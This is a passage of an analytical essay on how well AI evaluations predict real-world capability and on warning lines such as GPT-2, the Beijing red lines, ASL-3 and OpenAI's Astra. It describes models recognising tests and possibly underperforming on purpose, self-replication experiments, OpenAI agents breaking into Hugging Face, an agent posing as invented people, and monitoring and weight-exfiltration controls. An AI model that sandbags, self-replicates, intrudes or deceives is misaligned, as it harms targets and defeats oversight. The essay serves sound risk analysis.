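| Kwa, on Anthropic | Eight times as much code | At least twice the research output (estimate) |
| METR survey | Three times the speed | 1.4 to 2 times the value |
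| Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) | Some parts of AI research automated | No significant acceleration of AI research |

Google DeepMind's October 2026 report concludes that AI was automating some parts of the company's research, but that people remained involved and the research had not sped up significantly overall. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

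The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports his view that AI systems helping to build their successors had been a major factor in the company's recent gains and faster releases, though he didn't suggest that the process ran without people. Both accounts may be right, because the earlier report covers only the first of four models that Google released that autumn, and a company can release models more often without making faster progress. But the earlier report is a formal assessment, so it deserves more weight than an interview until Google publishes new measurements. The effect could also differ between companies, since METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

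### What the gap means for a takeover

These studies measure how much AI helps people, whereas a takeover would involve AI acting against them. Some of what slows AI down in a company would not slow down a hostile AI, which wouldn't need a colleague to approve its code or a customer to download it. A test of coding alone might therefore be a better guide to how quickly an AI could write malicious software than to how much it would speed up a company.

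But a hostile AI would have its own delays. It might write an attack in an hour and then wait weeks for a suitable target, or need help from a human who refused. As in the software example, speeding up the fast parts would save little time.

A large gap between performance on tests and on real work can also be a delay rather than a lasting limit. Naam calculated a thirtyfold gap between task lengths on METR's chart and inside OpenAI, which is about five doublings. If task lengths doubled every 3.6 months both in tests and at work, real work would reach today's test results in about a year and a half. The wait would be much longer if progress on real work were slower, which is likely where results are hard to check.

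METR's two trials provide some evidence that field results follow test scores. Within about a year, the returning developers went from probably losing time with AI to probably saving time, while METR's time horizon for leading models rose from one hour to several. Someone relying on the time horizon would have been right that AI was becoming more useful to these developers, but could not have worked out that the saving would be about 18%.

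### Why tests can be wrong in both directions

Tests overstate an AI's ability when the tasks are unusually clean or, as in the replication experiments, nobody is trying to stop it.

Test scores understate what a model can do outside the test when testers don't get the best out of it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems. According to the trade association techUK, it finds that the scaffolding around a model is still a key factor in improving performance. A determined user could therefore get more from a model than a tester who used a basic setup.

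Small budgets also lead testers to underestimate a model, which may be why Irregular reported weaker results for Astra than OpenAI did. If a model's score is still rising when the testers run out of money, their result is only a lower limit on what it can do. Testers could show whether the score was still rising by reporting results at several budgets.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is a more obvious problem for tests of propensity, because a model can behave well when it suspects it is being watched. It affects capability tests only if the model deliberately does badly, and recognising a test doesn't prove that it did. In its October report, Google nonetheless examines evaluation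 awareness and deliberate underperformance as part of its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

A test can fail models that have a dangerous ability and pass models that lack it, and these errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a model can do something dangerous in the real world. If 90% of models that can do it pass a good test, and 20% of those that can't also pass, then a pass should raise the estimate to 66% and a failure should lower it to 5%.

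If easy conditions let 60% of the incapable models pass, a pass raises the estimate only to 39%. If only half of the capable models pass the original test, because of weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance, a failure lowers the estimate only to 21%. Someone announcing that a model has reached a milestone should worry most about easy conditions, while a developer using a failed test to justify releasing a model should worry most about poor elicitation. Many tests of dangerous abilities have had both problems, with targets that were too easy and budgets that were too small.

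## Warning lines that were crossed without catastrophe

Since 2019, developers and scientists have called several levels of AI ability dangerous, and models have reached some of them without causing a catastrophe. Sceptics can reasonably ask why anyone should take the next warning seriously. The answer depends on what those developers and scientists predicted each time, which was often less dramatic than people remember.

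A *forecast of harm* is a prediction that something bad will probably happen once AI can do a certain thing. A *trigger for precautions* is a point at which developers should add safeguards, usually because they can no longer rule out serious harm. A *limit* is something AI should never do, or never be able to do.

A warning line can be a forecast of harm, a trigger for precautions, or a limit on what is allowed. Crossing a line safely is evidence against a forecast, as when a heavy lorry crosses a bridge that an engineer predicted would collapse under it. It counts against a trigger or a limit only to the extent that someone justified the line with a forecast of harm. A safe journey at night with the headlights on doesn't show that headlights are unnecessary, and getting home safely after speeding doesn't show that the speed limit is too low.

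### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and thought this might be only the "early beginnings" of such concerns. It did not predict a catastrophe or say how likely any of these harms were.

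OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it cautioned that it couldn't know of every threat. Researchers working with the company had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as AI-written text became more reliable and coherent.

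The delay in releasing GPT-2 was an imperfect safeguard. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several outside researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part during 2019, and one announced plans to publish his copy in defiance of the delay.

### The Beijing red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing agreed on five limits for AI. The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers replication and self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. It says no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It warns of possible catastrophe "within our lifetimes", so a few years without one don't contradict the warning.

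Nine months later, the group at Fudan University announced that AI had crossed the line on replication. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two freely available models had made working copies of themselves, one in five of ten trials and the other in nine of ten. The group repeated the claim in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025).

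Whether this crossed the Beijing line is debatable. The researchers had told the models to replicate, so the copying had human approval. But the Beijing scientists objected to the ability itself, and a model that can copy itself when told to could presumably do so without being told.

Unlike the Beijing scientists, Pan and colleagues described a specific harm. They wrote that if society remained unaware of the danger, AI systems would eventually "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings". Nothing like this has happened in the two years since, which counts against anyone who expected it quickly. But Pan and colleagues gave no date, and their forecast applied only if people remained unaware of the danger, which their paper was meant to prevent. It is therefore hard to see what could have proved them wrong by now.

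The Beijing scientists wanted governments to register powerful models and make access to global markets depend on rules that enforced the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* later called on developers to show national authorities that their systems would not cross those lines.

Meanwhile, AI developers were giving replication less weight. Anthropic demoted its replication threshold in October 2024, two months before the Fudan announcement, so it was probably not reacting to that result. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company originally chose replication partly to have a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that the level it had first considered didn't require stronger safeguards.

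The World Economic Forum (2025) defines its red lines by what AI systems do rather than what they can do. Its examples include unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's agents crossed the second line in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. The incident shows that declaring a limit isn't enough to enforce it, but it isn't evidence that the limit was misguided.

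### Precautions taken before the evidence was clear

In May 2025 Anthropic used its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. The capability threshold for these safeguards concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but its policy also required the safeguards if the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below it.

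One safeguard was a set of programs that monitored conversations and blocked dangerous information about weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security measures to protect the model's weights. For example, it limited how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are a large file, stealing them would then take longer and the thief would be easier to catch. The limit could also slow down a model trying to copy itself out.

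OpenAI took a similar step that July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, though it acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns this level to models that can give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The company associated the level with more frequent biological or chemical terrorist attacks.

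Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that ChatGPT agent answered four of ten questions correctly on one difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. On some other tests, the two did about equally well. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the same classification, with the same caveat.

Neither company had predicted that a biological attack would follow the release of its model. Both acted before they knew whether the danger was real, so the absence of an attack doesn't show that they were wrong to act.

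### The crossings of 2026

When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking in September 2026, its framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

In practice, the halt was partial. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back a large training run until 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. A security failure therefore seems to have prompted at least some of the caution that the threshold was supposed to ensure.

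The new safeguards were substantial. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI added monitoring that could stop the model during a task. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring needs about 20% more computing. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, so the thresholds may change again.

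Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February. The old version committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short.

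Anthropic has also had trouble defining a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of that automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic clarified the threshold in April and revised it in July. Under the July version, automation that only offsets a slowdown that would otherwise have happened doesn't count.

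METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is very close to this threshold. But the estimate's range extends well below a doubling, and the estimate doesn't show that progress will accelerate further.

The table lists the main lines and what became of them.

| Date | Declared by | What it said | Kind | What happened next | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
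| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 might help people produce deceptive text | Trigger | No strong evidence of misuse by November | Full release after nine months |
| March 2024 | IDAIS | AI should not be able to copy itself without human approval | Limit | Disputed claims that AI has crossed it | Repeated by IDAIS; developers demoted their own replication thresholds |
| December 2024 | Pan and colleagues | AI systems would eventually collude against people if the danger stayed unknown | Forecast | Nothing similar in two years | None; repeated claim of a crossing in 2025 |
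| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 might need ASL-3 safeguards | Trigger | Stronger safeguards, no known catastrophe | Commitment to pause dropped in 2026 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent might help beginners make biological weapons | Trigger | Stronger safeguards, no known catastrophe | Classification kept for GPT-5 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra could attack many well-protected systems | Trigger | Partial pauses, then release with safeguards | Framework being rewritten |
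| October 2026 | Anthropic | Small models may be able to spread by themselves soon after the end of 2026 | Forecast | Too early to tell | None so far |

Only two of the seven are forecasts, and Anthropic's is much easier to test than the Fudan group's. According to Nolan, the company expects that such an AI would spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If small models soon match the ability that Anthropic considers sufficient but still can't spread, its forecast will have been wrong. If they can spread but nobody releases one, the absence of an outbreak will be weaker evidence against the forecast.

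### How much quiet years count

Suppose one person thinks that crossing a certain line brings a 5% chance of catastrophe within two years, and another puts the chance at 0.1%. An observer starts out thinking that either view is equally likely to be right. If two years pass without a catastrophe, the worried view gave that outcome a 95% chance and the sceptical view gave it 99.9%. The observer's confidence in the worried view should now be

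0.95 / (0.95 + 0.999) ≈ 0.49

The odds have moved only from 50:50 to about 49:51. If the worried person had said 50%, the calculation would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.999), and the odds would move to about 33:67. Quiet years are therefore strong evidence against the view that disaster was likely soon, but very weak evidence against the view that it was possible though unlikely.

Evidence from repeated crossings without catastrophe accumulates slowly. Six independent crossings, each with the same 5% and 0.1% forecasts, would move the odds to about 43:57. It would take 44 to lower the observer's confidence in the worried view to 10%. Real crossings probably provide less evidence than independent ones would, because several involve the same models and safeguards.

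The worried participants in the 2023 forecasting study were closer to the 5% view than to the 50% view. Their median estimate of the risk was 20% by 2100. If that risk were spread evenly over the period, only about 1% would fall between the study and December 2026. They too expected no catastrophe by now.

Less than two years have passed since most of the lines in the table were crossed. OpenAI released Astra only three months ago. If a 5% risk of catastrophe were spread evenly over two years, three months without a catastrophe would barely change the observer's odds.

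Smaller harms are more useful for comparing the two views, because they are common enough to test forecasts within a few years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the worried person gives a 60% chance that AI agents will attack a real company without permission within two years of a warning line being crossed, and the sceptic gives 20%. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should then give the worried view a 75% chance of being right if such an attack happens, and about 33% if it doesn't.

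The Hugging Face incident was an attack of this kind, so it should raise people's confidence in anyone who had thought such an attack much more likely than others did. It is hard to say by how much, because the record above contains warnings and thresholds but hardly any probabilities.

### Repeated alarms, commercial motives and moving lines

People who keep issuing warnings without dates or probabilities can't be proven wrong, so the warnings shouldn't earn them credibility. This is a stronger argument for critics than counting the disasters that didn't happen. It is a fair criticism of the Fudan group's forecast, and of anyone who cites a crossed line as proof of danger without explaining what should happen next.

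Critics also suspect companies of exaggerating danger to make their products seem powerful. Lowe (2019), an AI researcher at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, discusses accusations in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that OpenAI had withheld the model to generate hype. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the software executive who dismissed Anthropic's October research, told the company to "stop confusing speculative scenarios with demonstrated capabilities".

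Companies benefit from such attention, but declaring a model dangerous can also be expensive, as the delays to Astra show. They also have a reason, then, to declare a crossing late or to loosen the threshold first. Neither motive shows whether a particular claim is true. Outside tests are more useful for that, such as the one in which the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could break into the institute's hardest simulated network. The Beijing statement came from a group of scientists, so product sales can't explain it.

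The complaint about moving lines is the best supported. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thinks doing so openly is better than quietly breaking the commitments later. An earlier post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, made a similar complaint about the release of Claude Opus 4. One commenter accepted that Anthropic had changed a commitment but asked whether it had technically broken one.

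Earlier in the month of that release, Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that they made little difference to the risks the standard addressed. Changing a threshold after learning more can be sensible, as it may have been for replication. But outsiders can't easily tell this from a company making its requirements easier to meet, especially when the change comes shortly before a release. They can at least judge each new model against both the original wording and the current one.

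### Whether the replies hold up

One reply to the critics is that nothing went wrong because the safeguards worked. Testing this requires comparing models with safeguards to similar models without them, because nothing would have gone wrong in either group if there had been no danger.

For GPT-2, that comparison supports the critics. Other researchers reproduced the model and OpenAI then released it in full, so precautions probably weren't the main reason for the lack of serious harm. The Hugging Face incident, by contrast, is some evidence that safeguards can prevent harm. It happened during a test with reduced restrictions, and OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped it, though this is only the company's own reconstruction.

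A better comparison for biological weapons may come from models that anyone can download. Once these match the models that prompted the precautions of 2025, people will be able to run them without a company monitoring their conversations. If such models circulate for years without being used in an attack, that would be good evidence that the companies had set their thresholds too low, though an attack that depended on one would be evidence against this.

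Another reply is that the danger is cumulative. If a takeover requires hacking, replication, money and human allies, then someone who fears a takeover shouldn't expect one when AI has gained only the first two. This is reasonable, but it can become an excuse for explaining away any warning line crossed without catastrophe, so people who hold this view should say in advance which combination of abilities would be enough and how soon they would expect trouble after AI had all of them.

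The last reply is that a line marked the beginning of a problem rather than its peak. This is convincing for GPT-2, because OpenAI said so at the time and some of what it feared did come later with better models. For example, an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests posed as several invented people. The reply is much weaker when someone makes it only after an expected harm has failed to appear.

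### The false-alarm effect

Even a justified warning can make people less responsive to the next one. Disaster researchers call this the "false-alarm" or "cry wolf" effect, and the evidence for it is mixed.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. The study could not directly observe whether people had ignored the warnings, but that is the obvious explanation.

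*Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found little sign of a cry-wolf effect among coastal residents of the Carolinas who had faced two hurricanes in one summer. An evacuation order that turned out to be unnecessary did not seem to be a major factor in whether people left the next time. Hurricanes give people days to follow the forecasts and decide for themselves, whereas a tornado warning may give them only minutes.

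AI warnings, like hurricane warnings, give people time to think, but they are harder to evaluate afterward. Few people can judge whether a model was close to helping someone build a weapon, so they may have little to go on besides the lack of a disaster. With hurricanes, everyone can see whether the storm arrived, and most people know somebody who has lived through one.

Even a warning system that works well will produce some false alarms. If a precaution reliably prevents a disaster and does a hundredth as much harm as the disaster would, it is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%. If every warning came at a risk just above that level, about 99 in 100 would be followed by no disaster even without the precaution. Someone who judged the system by how often disaster struck would abandon it long before the precaution was needed.

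Companies can reduce the damage to their credibility by saying that a threshold is a trigger for precautions, how likely they think the harm is, and what would make them withdraw the warning. Anthropic did some of this for Claude Opus 4 when it said it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. Readers can easily miss such caveats. Transformer quoted OpenAI's admission that it lacked definitive evidence about ChatGPT agent, but people who read only the headline would have seen that OpenAI "hits the biorisk alarm".
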